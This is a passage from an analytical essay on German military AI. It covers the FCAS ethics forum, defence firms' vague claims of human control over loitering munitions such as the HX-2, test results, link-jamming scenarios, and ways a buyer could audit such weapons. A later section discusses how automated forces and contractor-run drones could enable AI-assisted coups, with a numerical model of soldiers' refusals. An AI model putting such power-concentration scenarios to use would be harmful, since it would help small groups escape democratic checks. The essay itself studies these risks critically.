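The largest attempt to apply such ideas to a real weapon concerned the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a planned fighter for Germany, France and Spain that would fly with armed drones and share data through a combat cloud. Airbus and the Fraunhofer institute FKIE convened an expert panel on the responsible use of its technology. According to Janes, the 17 members first met in September 2019 and were to keep meeting for as long as the programme lasted. The FCAS Forum's *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System* lists a novelist, a theologian, a Foreign Office official, the political scientist Frank Sauer and several Airbus managers among the members.

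Airbus first checked eight possible uses of AI in FCAS against the European Union's assessment list for trustworthy AI. Its slides, *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (FCAS Forum, 2021), describe this as an initial approach from an engineering viewpoint. The company then hired Fraunhofer FKIE and DMI Solutions to build a demonstrator with the help of former fighter pilots. The goal, according to FKIE's *Explainable AI* (2021), was to lay the foundations for the certification and ethical approval of FCAS.

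In *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* (2022), Wolfgang Koch distinguishes two kinds of assistance in the design. *Cognitive* assistance supports perception by combining data from many sensors into one picture. *Volitive* assistance supports the will by turning a commander's decision into a long series of automatic commands. If she decides to destroy a radar, for example, the software might choose the drones, plan their routes and time the jamming. Koch cites Baudissin, who hoped in 1957 that automation would free people for work appropriate to human beings.

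Koch adds a check to each kind of help. *Reflective* assistance looks for reasons to distrust the picture, such as blind spots, false objects generated by the algorithm, or sensors an enemy has taken over. *Normative* assistance compares the available actions with the rules of engagement.

The two kinds of help pose different risks to the commander's responsibility. Help with perception can leave the whole decision to her, as long as the picture she gets does not mislead her. When a system helps carry out her will, one decision leads to many steps that she never sees, and she can answer for them only if she had a good idea beforehand of what they would be.

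In the planned trial, a user plays the operator of a drone that flies ahead of the fighter to find enemy air defences. He must detect, identify and track vehicles, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. When the AI marks an object, he can open a dialogue that enlarges the image, highlights the parts the software recognised and shows which sensor was decisive. The dialogue also checks the rules of engagement as far as fixed algorithms can. Koch insists that soldiers should not confirm recommendations without weighing them, but the dialogues are optional in his design, so an operator in a hurry can skip the information that would help him weigh a recommendation.

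Koch's paper is a proposal and contains no results comparing users with and without AI. Such a comparison could have shown how many vehicles each group missed, how many harmless ones it marked as hostile and how long it took. In September 2022 Koch wrote in Färber, Singer and colleagues' *Künstlich-intelligente Maschinen?* (2022) that the demonstrator was still in development. Grohs and Koch's slides *Ethics by Design fuer FCAS* (March 2023) gave its aims as revealing ethically relevant requirements and making users familiar with AI. Beside these aims, the slides showed "value elicitation process" with a question mark, although under IEEE 7000 a team elicits values before it writes requirements. The newest meeting record on the forum's website is also from March 2023. Pilots may well have used the demonstrator, but nobody seems to have published what they did with it.

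### The whaling ship

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, a January 2025 white paper by Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, gives a more concrete idea of what soldiers might see. It includes schematic screens for three scenarios. The paper came from staff at the sensor manufacturer Hensoldt and another Fraunhofer institute, IOSB, not from the FCAS panel.

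In one example, a submarine's software cannot determine whether a nearby vessel is civilian or military. It warns the officer, who has to click a button to continue, and then shows a heatmap of which parts of the image support each label. The bow supports the military label. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon and orders the submarine to dive out of the fishing boat's way.

Anneken and colleagues tried this on one photograph, which they had chosen for the purpose. Their model labeled the whaler a "training ship" with 28 percent confidence and a "patrol boat" with 20 percent. Both labels were wrong, and the software was useful only because it showed how low its confidence was. If it had shown 95 percent confidence in "patrol boat", the officer would presumably have received no warning and had less reason to zoom in. A heatmap shows which parts of a picture influenced the model,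 but the officer still has to identify what is in them, such as a harpoon.

In another scenario, sensors around a military camp pick up a group of people and a fast vehicle. Cameras show children playing and armed men on a truck. The software recommends asking the local police to lead the children away and suggests stronger measures against the truck. The officer can wait for more information or act before the software makes a recommendation, for instance after a radio call that isn't in the software's data. These are good features, and they match what Innere Führung expects of a soldier.

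In the third scenario, the software moves from pointing things out to answering the legal question of whether something is a valid target. An operator watching a city asks a chat assistant whether an armoured vehicle beside a school is an eligible target, and the assistant says no. Later, a second assistant reports that a convoy has passed certain coordinates and is now a valid target. The operator "verifies this and approves the target", but Anneken and colleagues don't describe what he checks, and he may be doing no more than consenting.

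The white paper reports no tests with soldiers. Each screen logs the officer's clicks. Anneken and colleagues expect this to ensure informed decisions, but a click doesn't prove that the officer's decision was informed. Fraunhofer IOSB went further in its press release, *Whitepaper zur ethischen Verantwortung beim Einsatz von KI in der militärischen Aufklärung* (2025), announcing that transparency, clear control mechanisms and explainable AI always preserve human control. The white paper's one photograph and set of drawings can't support that claim.

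### FCAS and NATO's toolkit today

The aircraft Koch designed his demonstrator for will not be built in its planned form. taz's *Merz und Macron beenden Zusammenarbeit an Kampfjet-Projekt* (2026) reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron agreed on 8 June 2026 to stop the project. Airbus and its French partner Dassault had quarrelled for months. Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse* (2026) describes plans by Airbus and seven other companies, including Hensoldt, to build a successor. The alternative is to join GCAP, the fighter programme of Britain, Italy and Japan. Defence minister Boris Pistorius expects a decision in principle by the end of March 2027, according to aero.de's *Pistorius* (2026).

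IEEE 7000 starts from a particular system, and Germany currently has no replacement for FCAS. Airbus and Hensoldt could carry their work over to a German-led fighter, whose specification would still be open. If Germany joined GCAP, partners with no equivalent of Innere Führung would probably have settled many of the requirements already.

NATO's responsible-AI toolkit is meant to help project teams apply the alliance's principles. Anneken and colleagues list these as lawfulness, responsibility, accountability, explainability, traceability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. Hofstetter, who has represented Germany on NATO's review board for data and AI, wrote with Verbovszky in 2023 that NATO was considering whether to reuse or amend IEEE 7000, and that a NATO risk-assessment tool could supplement the standard. NATO does not appear to have announced that it has adopted IEEE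 7000, and there is no public sign that a German weapon has passed or failed a check with the toolkit. A pass would show little about whether a weapon is compatible with Innere Führung, because none of the principles concerns a soldier's conscience.

### When the rule is wrong

The main objection to this approach is that a requirement records what people judged right when they wrote it, while a soldier needs a conscience most when the rule turns out to be wrong. Suppose the developers of the Smart Gepard forbid it to fire into the airspace over a hospital, and an attack drone then dives towards the hospital. The rule was meant to protect the patients, but it stops the only gun that could save them. The developers can add an exception, but they will not think of every such case.

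Hofstetter and Verbovszky make part of this objection themselves. They argue that law leaves people free because they can break it, whereas a car that won't start until everyone has buckled up coerces them. They use this contrast to argue that a machine cannot be a moral agent, but it also counts against any requirement that takes a choice away from the soldier.

Koch replies that engineers need not write conscience into software. He thinks that responsibility includes the willingness to act well when rules are missing or contradict one another, and that reducing human action to rules "seems impossible". Drawing on the lawyer Tassilo Singer, he accepts that programmers cannot at present code the principle of proportionality, which requires someone to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. They can code simpler limits, such as a no-fly zone or a minimum probability below which the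 system may not attack automatically. But he warns that such a threshold might imply that killing two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable. He therefore thinks the software should apply the simple part of the rules and leave the difficult part to a human, who has more time for it because the machine handles the routine.

This is a good reply for systems that wait for a human. Requiring that the operator can see the video, ask for more and decline does not settle in advance which targets are right. The reply also suggests how to treat a fixed limit, such as a lock that prevents firing. The lock can be wrong, as at the hospital, but a named commander could have the power to lift it and answer for doing so. A rule that lets the system fire unless someone objects is much worse, because the court protected Major Pfaff's freedom to refuse on grounds of conscience.

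Koch weakens his reply when he adds that the system might take over more of the difficult part as operators come to trust it. Trust can grow simply because nothing has gone wrong for a year, but that doesn't show that a program can weigh a school against a rocket launcher. The system should take over a task from a person only when tests show that it can do that task.

Developers also decide in advance what a soldier can have scruples about. If the display reduces a street to vehicles and threat levels, the operator will never see the school bags on the pavement. Leaving the judgment to a human also no longer helps once a weapon has lost contact with its crew. When the loitering munitions reached the refugees, nobody could use the judgment that the engineers had left to a human. Better requirements could only have limited beforehand how long and over what area the weapons operated.

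A wrong rule does less damage if soldiers can get it changed. Major General Michael Färber, who commanded the Bundeswehr's IT command, and his colleagues describe a platform of reusable software modules in which a change made at one point immediately applies throughout the system. The army could use it to correct a bad rule overnight, but could also spread one just as fast. A requirement in the spirit of Innere Führung would let any operator report from the screen that a rule had produced a wrong result, and would oblige a named officer to answer within a week. IEEE 7000 allows such a requirement, but somebody has to ask for it. The officers whom Hofstetter and Verbovszky quote asked for realistic training, known error rates and the freedom to leave the machine switched off.

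## What German defence companies claim about human control

Operators can leave an AI function switched off only if the manufacturer has provided a switch. The Bundeswehr will soon depend on three German companies to provide one. In February 2026 it signed contracts for two loitering munitions: the HX-2 from Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021 that develops military AI, and the Virtus from the Berlin start-up Stark Defence. In April the long-established arms maker Rheinmetall won a contract for its FV-014 drone.

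### "In or on the loop"

Two trade sites describe Helsing's HX-2 drone in nearly identical words, which probably come from the company's publicity. According to MilitaryLeak's *German Armed Forces Embraces Autonomous Strike with AI-Powered HX-2 Loitering Munitions* (2025), a human operator remains "in or on the loop for all critical decisions". Meta-Defense (2025) attributes much the same phrase to public documentation on the drone.

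The word "or" joins two different arrangements, because only an operator in the loop has to approve each attack. A company that promises one or the other is committed only to the weaker one. Helsing would keep its promise even if every HX-2 attacked ten seconds after finding a vehicle, as long as someone was watching and could stop it.

The word "critical" is almost as vague. heise online's *Swarm formation* reports that, according to Helsing, humans must be involved in critical decisions, such as those about life and death. But a person can be involved in a decision without making it, and a strike includes more than one decision about life and death. An officer makes one when she orders a launch against a reported tank, and another when she confirms the tank on video half an hour later. If only the launch counts as critical, the drone may do the rest alone. The defence ministry also uses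 "critical" without defining it in its 2026 AI concept, so the ministry and Helsing could agree on the wording but mean different things by it.

Helsing's managers have also described human control in other ways. When the company unveiled the HX-2 drone, co-founder Gundbert Scherf promised "full human control and oversight" (Helsing, 2024). Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*, based on a company media day in July 2025, describes a human in the loop. UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* reports that co-founder Niklas Köhler presented the HX-2 at another briefing as a weapon with an operator on the loop.

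These could all be honest descriptions of one drone with several settings. *Helsing's HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac* (Barone, 2026) describes a training simulator with several autonomy modes, in which operators can move between "highly assisted and more manual control" as their procedures and confidence develop. If the real drone works the same way, the "or" is accurate, and the important question is who chooses the mode. A tired crew that is free to choose will probably pick the mode that requires the least effort.

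### Rheinmetall, Stark and Quantum Systems

Rheinmetall's chief executive, Armin Papperger, has made the firmest statement. According to stol.it, he told the news agency dpa in June 2026 that his company makes "not a single system" in which a human does not take the final decision. He said there is always a human in the loop.

Papperger's version contains no "or", and "final" is clearer than "critical" because it specifies where in the sequence the decision comes. But his statement may be too absolute. Rheinmetall also builds air-defence guns, and when a crew sets one to automatic, nobody approves the individual shots. His statement is true of that gun only if setting it to automatic counts as the final decision. By the same reasoning, it would be true of a loitering munition that someone launched and then left unsupervised. In its April announcement, Rheinmetall called the FV-014 an "autonomous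 drone" that would let the Bundeswehr strike in a "controlled" manner. Both adjectives can apply if the drone flies by itself and a soldier releases each strike, which is presumably what Papperger means.

In StratPost's *Rheinmetall CEO Urges Human Control of AI Weapons*, the CEO says companies could already leave the decision to AI, but Rheinmetall and its NATO customers do not want to. He adds that it would become difficult if an enemy army did so. He therefore wants an ethics council or the United Nations, rather than companies, to set worldwide rules similar to those for nuclear weapons. The Geneva conference in November did not produce any.

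Calibre Defence likewise reports that Helsing could technically hand the decision to attack to a machine but declines to for ethical reasons. In both companies, then, human control depends on a policy that managers can change. Papperger has also said that the pressure to change it would be greatest in a war against an army that has no such policy.

Stark emphasises speed in its account of a Bundeswehr exercise with drone swarms. It describes how reconnaissance drones, its command software Minerva and the Virtus worked together to shorten the time between detecting and attacking a target. The account does not mention a human decision, but there may well have been one. CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026) reprints a Bundeswehr press text that describes both the Virtus and the HX-2 as attacking "after a decision by the operator".

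Quantum Systems, another German drone maker, supplied the Vector reconnaissance drone for the same exercise. Stark's account does not quote anyone from the company on human control. A promise that humans take the final decision would commit the maker of a reconnaissance drone to little, because its product only finds targets. A more useful promise would cover what the drone's pictures show the person who decides and how quickly.

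### Democracy, ethics and Innere Führung

None of these statements appeals to Innere Führung. Papperger speaks of his company's "ethical approach". Helsing's *Dedication To Mission* bases its case on democratic values and open societies, and calls protecting them a civic duty. Helsing has guidelines for choosing which countries to sell to and holds regular ethics workshops for its staff.

Helsing has an obvious commercial reason to appeal to democracy rather than to Innere Führung. It supplies Ukraine and has worked on trials with Britain and France, whose officers have little reason to care about a German doctrine. But an appeal to democracy also covers less. It helps a company decide who gets the weapon, while Innere Führung concerns the soldier who uses it and whether she understands what she is doing. Even a flawless democracy could give its operators a screen that leaves them unable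 to judge anything. Some people in German industry do start from the doctrine, such as Yvonne Hofstetter of 21strategies, but her company's project develops decision software, not strike drones.

Helsing comes closest to the doctrine when it writes that how well a human scrutinises AI depends strongly on mental load, tiredness, how reliable the AI seems and the design of the screen. This is a better account of the problem than most officials give, and it implies that putting a human in the loop isn't enough. Helsing says it has to build solutions to these problems every day. It does not appear to have published how often HX-2 operators confirm a false target, which would show whether the solutions work.

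### The HX-2 from target to impact

The fullest public account of an HX-2 attack comes from Köhler's briefing, as UAS Vision relays it:

1. Someone identifies a target, with any kind of reconnaissance, and sends the drone its coordinates and a description such as "main battle tank in position".
2. The operator orders the launch.
3. The drone flies to the area and looks for the reported target by itself. According to Calibre Defence, it can navigate without satellite signals by comparing the ground below with a stored map.
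4. The operator confirms that the drone has found the right target.
5. The drone attacks on its own.

By the usual definition, this puts the operator *in* the loop, because the drone waits for her approval. Köhler therefore describes stricter human control than his label implies. He may have used the term loosely, or the drone may have another mode that needs no human confirmation. UAS Vision adds that drones like the HX-2 can complete missions without human input.

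The operator's confirmation matters because the target report may be old. The HX-2 has a range of up to 100 kilometres, which takes about 27 minutes to fly at its top speed of 220 kilometres an hour. By then the tank may have left and an ambulance may have parked in its place. When the operator confirms, she can see the place as it is at that moment, which she could not do at launch.

After that, the operator soon loses any influence over the drone. Köhler says that the last three seconds determine whether the drone hits. In that time, at top speed, it covers about 180 metres and corrects for wind and the target's movement within milliseconds. An operator who saw a child run into view could hardly react in time.

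Nobody has said publicly whether she could call off the strike before those last seconds. Doing so should be technically simple while the radio link works, and the phrase "on the loop" implies that she could. Opposition members of parliament asked the government about this in connection with 4,000 Helsing drones for Ukraine, and also asked whether the drones could choose between several targets. In its reply, the Bundestag's *Zum möglichen Einsatz von KI-Drohnen aus deutscher Ko-Produktion in der Ukraine* (2025), the government declined to answer either question because the details would reveal Ukraine's military capabilities. The order was for the older HF-1, but Calibre Defence reports that the HX-2 uses the same software.

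Köhler also described functions that Helsing may add later. The drone could choose its angle of attack to hit a tank where its protection is weakest. If the tank's crew set off smoke grenades, the drone could break off and attack again once the smoke had cleared. This would make it a more effective weapon, but the operator would have confirmed the target before the smoke went up, and the crew might climb out with their hands raised while it cleared. Helsing would have to decide whether the drone needs a new confirmation before it attacks again.

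### When the enemy jams the radio link

What a jammed link does to human control depends on when it happens.

| The link fails | What the operator has decided | What the drone can do |
|---|---|---|
| On the way to the target area | To launch against a reported target | Search alone, or give up |
| After the drone finds a target, before confirmation | To launch against a reported target | Attack without confirmation, wait, or give up |
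| After confirmation | To attack this particular target | Complete the attack, with nobody able to stop it |

Published accounts disagree about how much the HX-2 does alone. Calibre Defence mentions only automatic tracking in the final phase, which lets the drone hit its target even if the link fails. A human could still be confirming every target. Meta-Defense describes a drone that searches for, re-identifies and then strikes its target after losing the link. Similarly, in *Helsing to mass-produce AI-enabled HX-2 UAV in UK*, published by the defence publisher Janes in December 2024, Rozouvan inferred from Helsing's claim of immunity to jamming that the drone could still search for, identify and engage targets without its operator.

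A human did choose the reported tank, and "re-identify" may mean only that the drone finds it again. This could also explain why Navy Leaders' *Helsing Launches HX-2 Strike Drone From Littoral Boat For First Time* describes the drone as able to engage targets without a link, but with a human in the loop for all strike decisions. Both statements can be true if the human decides before the link fails. The strike decision may then be the launch order, given up to half an hour before impact.

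How the Bundeswehr's version will behave isn't public. Another design is possible, since the Virtus can fly back to its operator if it finds no target, according to The Jerusalem Post. Helsing or the ministry could settle the matter by stating that the HX-2 attacks only targets that a human has confirmed. The ministry's nine conditions for human control do not require either of them to say this.

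Ukraine seems to have taken a stricter line on *automatic target recognition*, software that detects objects and classifies them, for instance as a tank or a bus. Fiorenza reports in *Ukraine conflict* that Helsing's head of sales, Simon Brünjes, told journalists in July 2025 that Ukraine would not use this function of the HX-2, to avoid hitting civilian sites such as kindergartens. If so, Ukraine thought the risk of error too high even though it is fighting for its survival and has strong reason to want drones that resist jamming. The remark also suggests that customers can use the HX-2 without this function.

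This is a single remark by a sales manager about a customer, and Ukraine's practice may have changed. By March 2026, according to Barone, Helsing was saying that Ukrainian forces had used its software for target recognition, possibly in other products. Forgoing target recognition also has a drawback, because a drone that can't recognise a tank presumably can't find one by itself, so its operator needs a working video link.

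### Faults and test results

Helsing's HX-2 did badly in some early reports from the front. According to a German defence ministry presentation from November 2025, seen by Bloomberg and described by Kyiv Post, only 25 percent of the drones launched in tests by a Ukrainian regiment. They also lacked the AI components for guidance en route and in the final phase, and for visual target acquisition. UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks*, a summary of the same reporting, mentions only that some software functions were absent, but adds that the launch catapult had faults and that jamming disrupted the connection to the operator. According to Militarnyi's *WELT*, the newspaper Welt obtained a Ukrainian document that counted five hits in 14 uses. The reasons for the low hit rate included unstable video and limited ability to acquire targets.

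Helsing disputes this. Helsing (2026) said in a statement that the HX-2 had passed its frontline tests, that Ukraine had approved it for use, and that the unit that tested it had then asked for over 1,000 more. A spokesperson told DW that the first results were "encouraging".

The reported faults affect human control as well as reliability. A drone without automatic guidance in the final phase depends on its operator until impact, which gives the operator the most control but also makes the drone most vulnerable to jamming. Unstable video weakens human judgment, because an operator who is still in the loop has little to judge by when confirming a target from a flickering picture.

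Stark also had failures in late 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, its Virtus drone missed on both attempts at a British exercise in Kenya and failed twice in a German trial. In Germany, one drone veered off course, its battery caught fire and the wreckage fell into a wood.

In December 2025 General Breuer nevertheless credited both drones with a hit probability of more than 90 percent, according to Kohanets and Frolova in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*. A drone with a 90 percent hit probability would score five or fewer hits in 14 attempts only about once in 800,000 such series, so chance cannot explain the gap between Breuer's figure and the Ukrainian one. The conditions, the software or the method of counting must have differed. The most likely difference is heavy jamming at the front, which is also where human control is hardest to keep.

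Both drones have since passed tests with live warheads. hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026) dates the Virtus tests to late August and the HX-2 tests to mid-November. Höller's *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026) points out that the procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rates. The tests covered only the sequence from the final approach to the effect of the warhead.

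The trials therefore show that the drones can hit a target someone has given them, but not whether they find the right target or what they do if the link fails before anyone has confirmed it. In a Bundeswehr photograph, a Virtus dives towards a Leopard 1 tank at the edge of a field. A test of target recognition would need a few civilian lorries beside the tank. The Bundeswehr still has time for such a test because overall qualification is continuing. Firm orders so far cover only the munitions needed for qualification, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026).

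### Altra and the combat aircraft

Altra is Helsing's software for linking reconnaissance with weapons. According to Barone, it combines data from many sources, recognises targets, recommends attacks and coordinates drones and artillery. It can therefore influence a strike well before an HX-2 operator confirms anything. If Altra has produced the target report and the drone's software then finds a matching object, the operator sees matching results from two programs made by the same company. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, especially if both programs were trained on similar images.

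Helsing says Altra increases fighting power tenfold by speeding up decisions and reducing operators' work, though Barone notes that outsiders can hardly verify this. MilitaryLeak praises Altra for giving operators *more* time to assess the situation. Both claims could be true if operators kept the time the software saves, but Helsing also wants single operators to control whole swarms. When it linked Altra to the command software of the Danish company Systematic, the stated aim was "less operators and more drones", according to Rozouvan (2025), in *DSEI 2025*.

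Suppose ten drones reach their area together and each finds a target. If the operator needs three minutes to check each target properly, the last drone has to wait 27 minutes. STARK (2026) gives the Virtus an endurance of up to 90 minutes, so a drone that has already flown for 70 minutes could not wait that long, and the operator would have to rush the checks or lose some of her drones.

Helsing is also developing a combat aircraft, the CA-1 Europa. *Helsing und Hensoldt machen Fortschritte bei CA-1* (2026) describes it as an uncrewed, AI-controlled jet for attacking ground targets. In September 2026 Helsing reported that Centaur, its AI pilot, had beaten human pilots several times in simulated air combat. The CA-1 is due to first fly in 2027, according to ntv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026).

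The simulated fights show that Centaur flies well against enemy pilots, but they don't test attacks on ground targets near civilians, such as tanks parked beside a school. Requiring a human to approve each manoeuvre in such a fight would give up the AI's advantage in speed. For a jet like the CA-1, humans would instead have to control the choice of target and the release of the weapon. Germany could write that division between human and AI into the purchase contract.

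### Precision under jamming

The companies' best argument is that autonomy can make a human decision more effective. Scherf said in 2024 that electronic warfare had threatened to erode operators' ability to act, and that Helsing was restoring it. For example, an operator might confirm a tank beside a farmhouse as the target, and the enemy might then jam the link to her drone during the last kilometre. A drone that depends on radio control would fly on blind and may explode in the farmhouse. One with automatic tracking would hit the tank, as she intended. Without such a drone, her army might shell the area instead and accept that many rounds would miss.

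This is convincing from the moment she confirms the target, because the software then takes no decision away from her and civilians nearby are safer than they would be under a stray drone. It is much less convincing for the period before confirmation, because precision only means that the drone hits whatever the software has selected, even if that is a bus.

There is still little evidence for even the stronger half of the argument. The reports from Ukraine are not a fair test of it if the drones there lacked the functions in question. The tests in Meppen could support it only if the Bundeswehr jammed the link during some of the flights and published the results.

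### How a buyer could check

Vagueness about such weapons is also common outside Germany. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) notes that governments and manufacturers often leave unclear what the targeting software in loitering munitions can do and whether anyone has used it without human oversight.

The Bundeswehr could make payment conditional on the drone never attacking an unconfirmed target, even after losing its link. It has disclosed that its contracts contain termination criteria and innovation clauses, but the press text that CPM Defence Network reprints does not list the criteria. The innovation clause is meant to keep the drones up to date for years, according to Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026). That is sensible because the technology changes quickly, but a brigade may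 one day use software very different from the version that passed testing in 2026. The contract should therefore require the company to repeat the tests of human control after every relevant update.

Reviewers with access to the source code could check whether the drone can ever start an attack without a confirmation. They could not learn from the code alone why a neural network mistakes a milk lorry for a rocket launcher, because that depends on what the network learned from its training data. The government told parliament in January 2025 that no German agency had helped to program the AI in the drones for Ukraine. It doesn't seem to have said whether the Bundeswehr may read the code of its own drones. Heise reports that Helsing encrypts the software and protects it against re-engineering. This is prudent when drones can fall into Russian hands, but it means a buyer needs a contractual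 right of access. Helsing could hardly object to such a right in principle, since it says that such technology should be "understandable, transparent and auditable".

A useful log would record the drone's mode, the state of the link, what the operator saw and how long she took to decide. An inspector could then count the attacks made without confirmation and find operators who approve everything in two seconds. The government declined to say whether anyone stores and analyses the data from the drones in Ukraine. Secrecy is reasonable for that data, but less so for data from training flights in Lower Saxony.

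To check the claims about human control, testers would have to jam the link before and after confirmation, place civilian vehicles near the target and have the operator call off some attacks late. The government has disclosed that both drones passed their live-fire tests, but it has not published results for any of these situations.

The buyer of an HX-2 should be able to switch off target recognition, set what the drone does if it loses its link, and lock both settings so that neither a hurried crew nor the manufacturer can change them unnoticed. The government has published nothing about the settings of the Bundeswehr's version. In its January 2025 reply, it said that Helsing's drones for Ukraine were not fully autonomous weapons because they were not entirely beyond human control. By that standard, an HX-2 that attacked without confirmation after losing its link would not be fully autonomous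 either, since a human had launched it.

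## Whether automation weakens the citizen in uniform's democratic role

Supporters of Innere Führung have usually wanted soldiers to do more than launch a weapon. In *The Citizen in Uniform, Now and in the Future* (2018), Vice Admiral Joachim Rühle, then the Bundeswehr's vice chief of defence, wrote that soldiers act in the name of society and parliament. If so, it matters to a democracy how many and which citizens take part in using force.

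Advocates of the citizen in uniform claim four benefits for democracy. Soldiers can refuse when a government orders unlawful force. They carry the values of civilian life into the army. They go home and tell others what the army and war are like. And because they may die, the government has to justify a war to their families and to voters. Automation could weaken some of these benefits and leave others intact.

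### How many people would have to refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could slowly erode people's influence, describes two ways armies and police tie a government to its population. If a government badly harms the people from whom it recruits, its own forces may overthrow it or let others do so. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both checks. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how small groups might seize power, also notes that even dictators rely on others today, because military force requires personnel. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* had already warned in 2014 that robot soldiers might tempt leaders to take control of the government.

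Two hypothetical forces have the same firepower. One has 1,000 soldiers, and the other has 20 operators, a large fleet of armed drones and a contractor that maintains the software. A government that has lost an election orders its force to fire on a crowd outside parliament. German law forbids soldiers to obey such an order, but the operation fails only if enough of them refuse. If a force has *n* members and needs *k* of them to carry out the order, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to stop it. If the larger force needs 700 people and the smaller one needs 8, that means 301 refusals in the larger force and 13 in the smaller one.

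| Force | People needed | Refusals that stop the operation | Share of the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 soldiers | 700 | 301 | 30 percent |
| 20 operators | 8 | 13 | 65 percent |
| 20 operators, any of whom can run all the drones | 1 | 20 | 100 percent |
| 20 operators, but the contractor can run the drones alone | 0 | All 20 are not enough | – |

The automated force can be harder to stop, even though it takes only 13 refusals instead of 301, because those 13 are about two-thirds of the operators. Suppose everyone in both forces has a 40 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. About 400 of the 1,000 soldiers would refuse, and the operation would almost certainly fail. About 8 of the 20 operators would refuse, but the other 12 would be more than enough, and the drones would attack in roughly 98 cases out of 100.

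These numbers are invented, and real soldiers influence one another. A respected sergeant may lead a whole platoon to refuse or to obey. The result also depends heavily on how many operators the force can spare. If the automated force needed 14 of its 20 operators, seven refusals would be enough to stop the operation, and it would fail in about three cases out of four.

A government planning a crime would also choose who carried it out. If only one soldier in a thousand were willing to fire on the crowd, the Bundeswehr would have about 190 of them. That would be far too few for the larger force but more than enough for the smaller one, once they were trained to use the drones.

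If the contractor's engineers can run the drones from their own offices, the attack can go ahead without any soldiers, even if the military operators refuse. If the drones need a daily access code from the company, though, one manager could stop the attack by withholding it. As a civilian, she would not be disobeying a military order, so refusing may be easier for her than for a soldier. But she could also block a lawful operation because the company's owners dislike it.

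A larger force has safeguards that are not in the table. A thousand soldiers need fuel, ammunition and transport, so thirty drivers might be able to stop them. Many people also hear about the order beforehand and can warn a member of parliament, the parliamentary commissioner or a newspaper. Automated forces need mechanics and programmers too, but most of them finish their work months earlier and may never learn what it was for. Major Pfaff did suspect what his software might support, and his refusal let him follow his conscience but did not stop the war.

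Having large numbers of soldiers makes refusal possible but doesn't guarantee it. The Wehrmacht had millions of soldiers and still carried out criminal orders. Soldiers also commit crimes that nobody ordered. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets out the argument that machines could apply the law of war more consistently than people because they feel neither fear nor anger. That could save civilians under a lawful government, but under a criminal one the weapons would carry out orders without the hesitation a soldier might show.

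*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI that controls dangerous weapons can leave room for human disobedience. Engineers could leave some by building the drones to attack only if 15 of the 20 operators consent. Six refusals would then stop an attack, the same share as in the larger force. But an enemy who killed or cut off six operators would leave the force unable to attack, and anyone who controlled the software could lower the number of consents required. The rule would make most sense for attacks on ground targets inside Germany in peacetime, when there is seldom an honest reason to hurry.

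### Values from civilian life

Baudissin wanted the army and society to influence each other. Kutz writes in *Innere Führung in Zeiten des Umbruchs* that recruits were supposed to experience in daily service the freedom they would defend, so that even indifferent ones would become democrats. The army in turn needed soldiers from across society. Kutz warned in 2005 that if the army kept its traditional style, fewer young people would want to join, and those who did would come from a politically narrower group.

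A very small force can be unrepresentative by chance alone. If a group makes up 5 percent of society, 20 randomly chosen operators have about a 36 percent chance of including none of its members, while 1,000 randomly chosen soldiers would include about 50 of them. In practice, selection wouldn't be random, because the Bundeswehr would look for people who work well with screens and the contractor for engineers. These recruits needn't be worse citizens. An operator who goes home to her family every evening may stay closer to civilian life than a soldier in barracks.

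A soldier would hear fewer objections at work if her colleagues had similar backgrounds and training. Rühle expects soldiers to become more diverse in their values and origins, and worries that this will make agreement harder. That is difficult for a commander, but it is partly an advantage for the citizen in uniform's democratic role, because someone in the unit has to find an order strange before anyone questions it, and this is more likely when soldiers differ.

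Replacing soldiers with contractors removes another democratic check. Kutz contrasts the citizen in uniform with a mercenary army and holds that soldiers must know and broadly accept the political aims of a mission. A government therefore has to persuade its own troops of those aims, but it can hire a company's engineers without persuading them.

### Knowledge of the army and of war

Conscription once spread knowledge of the Bundeswehr widely. In *Eine gesellschaftliche Verantwortung für den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz?*, an essay in the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's volume, Serap Güler, a member of the Bundestag, writes that tens of thousands of young men came into contact with the Bundeswehr each year, and more than 150,000 a year at times in the 1990s. Nearly every German knew someone who had served. When she wrote the essay, only about 15,000 soldiers a year were joining. She also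 reports that in some surveys only a quarter of respondents had heard of Resolute Support, the Afghanistan mission in which the Bundeswehr took part for six years.

Most of those conscripts came home knowing about barracks life but little about war. Twenty drone operators might know a great deal about killing, because they watch it on video, but they would have only twenty families to tell, and secrecy rules would limit what they could say. Automation therefore reduces the number of people who learn about war by taking part, and the number who hear about it from someone they trust, but not necessarily how much each participant learns.

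The Bundeswehr could counteract this by giving some short-service soldiers work with targeting software. A volunteer who had spent several months checking its proposals could tell friends, in general terms, how much checking soldiers really did. But commanders would have good reason to prefer specialists, because someone who leaves after six months has barely finished training.

### Soldiers' lives and the decision for war

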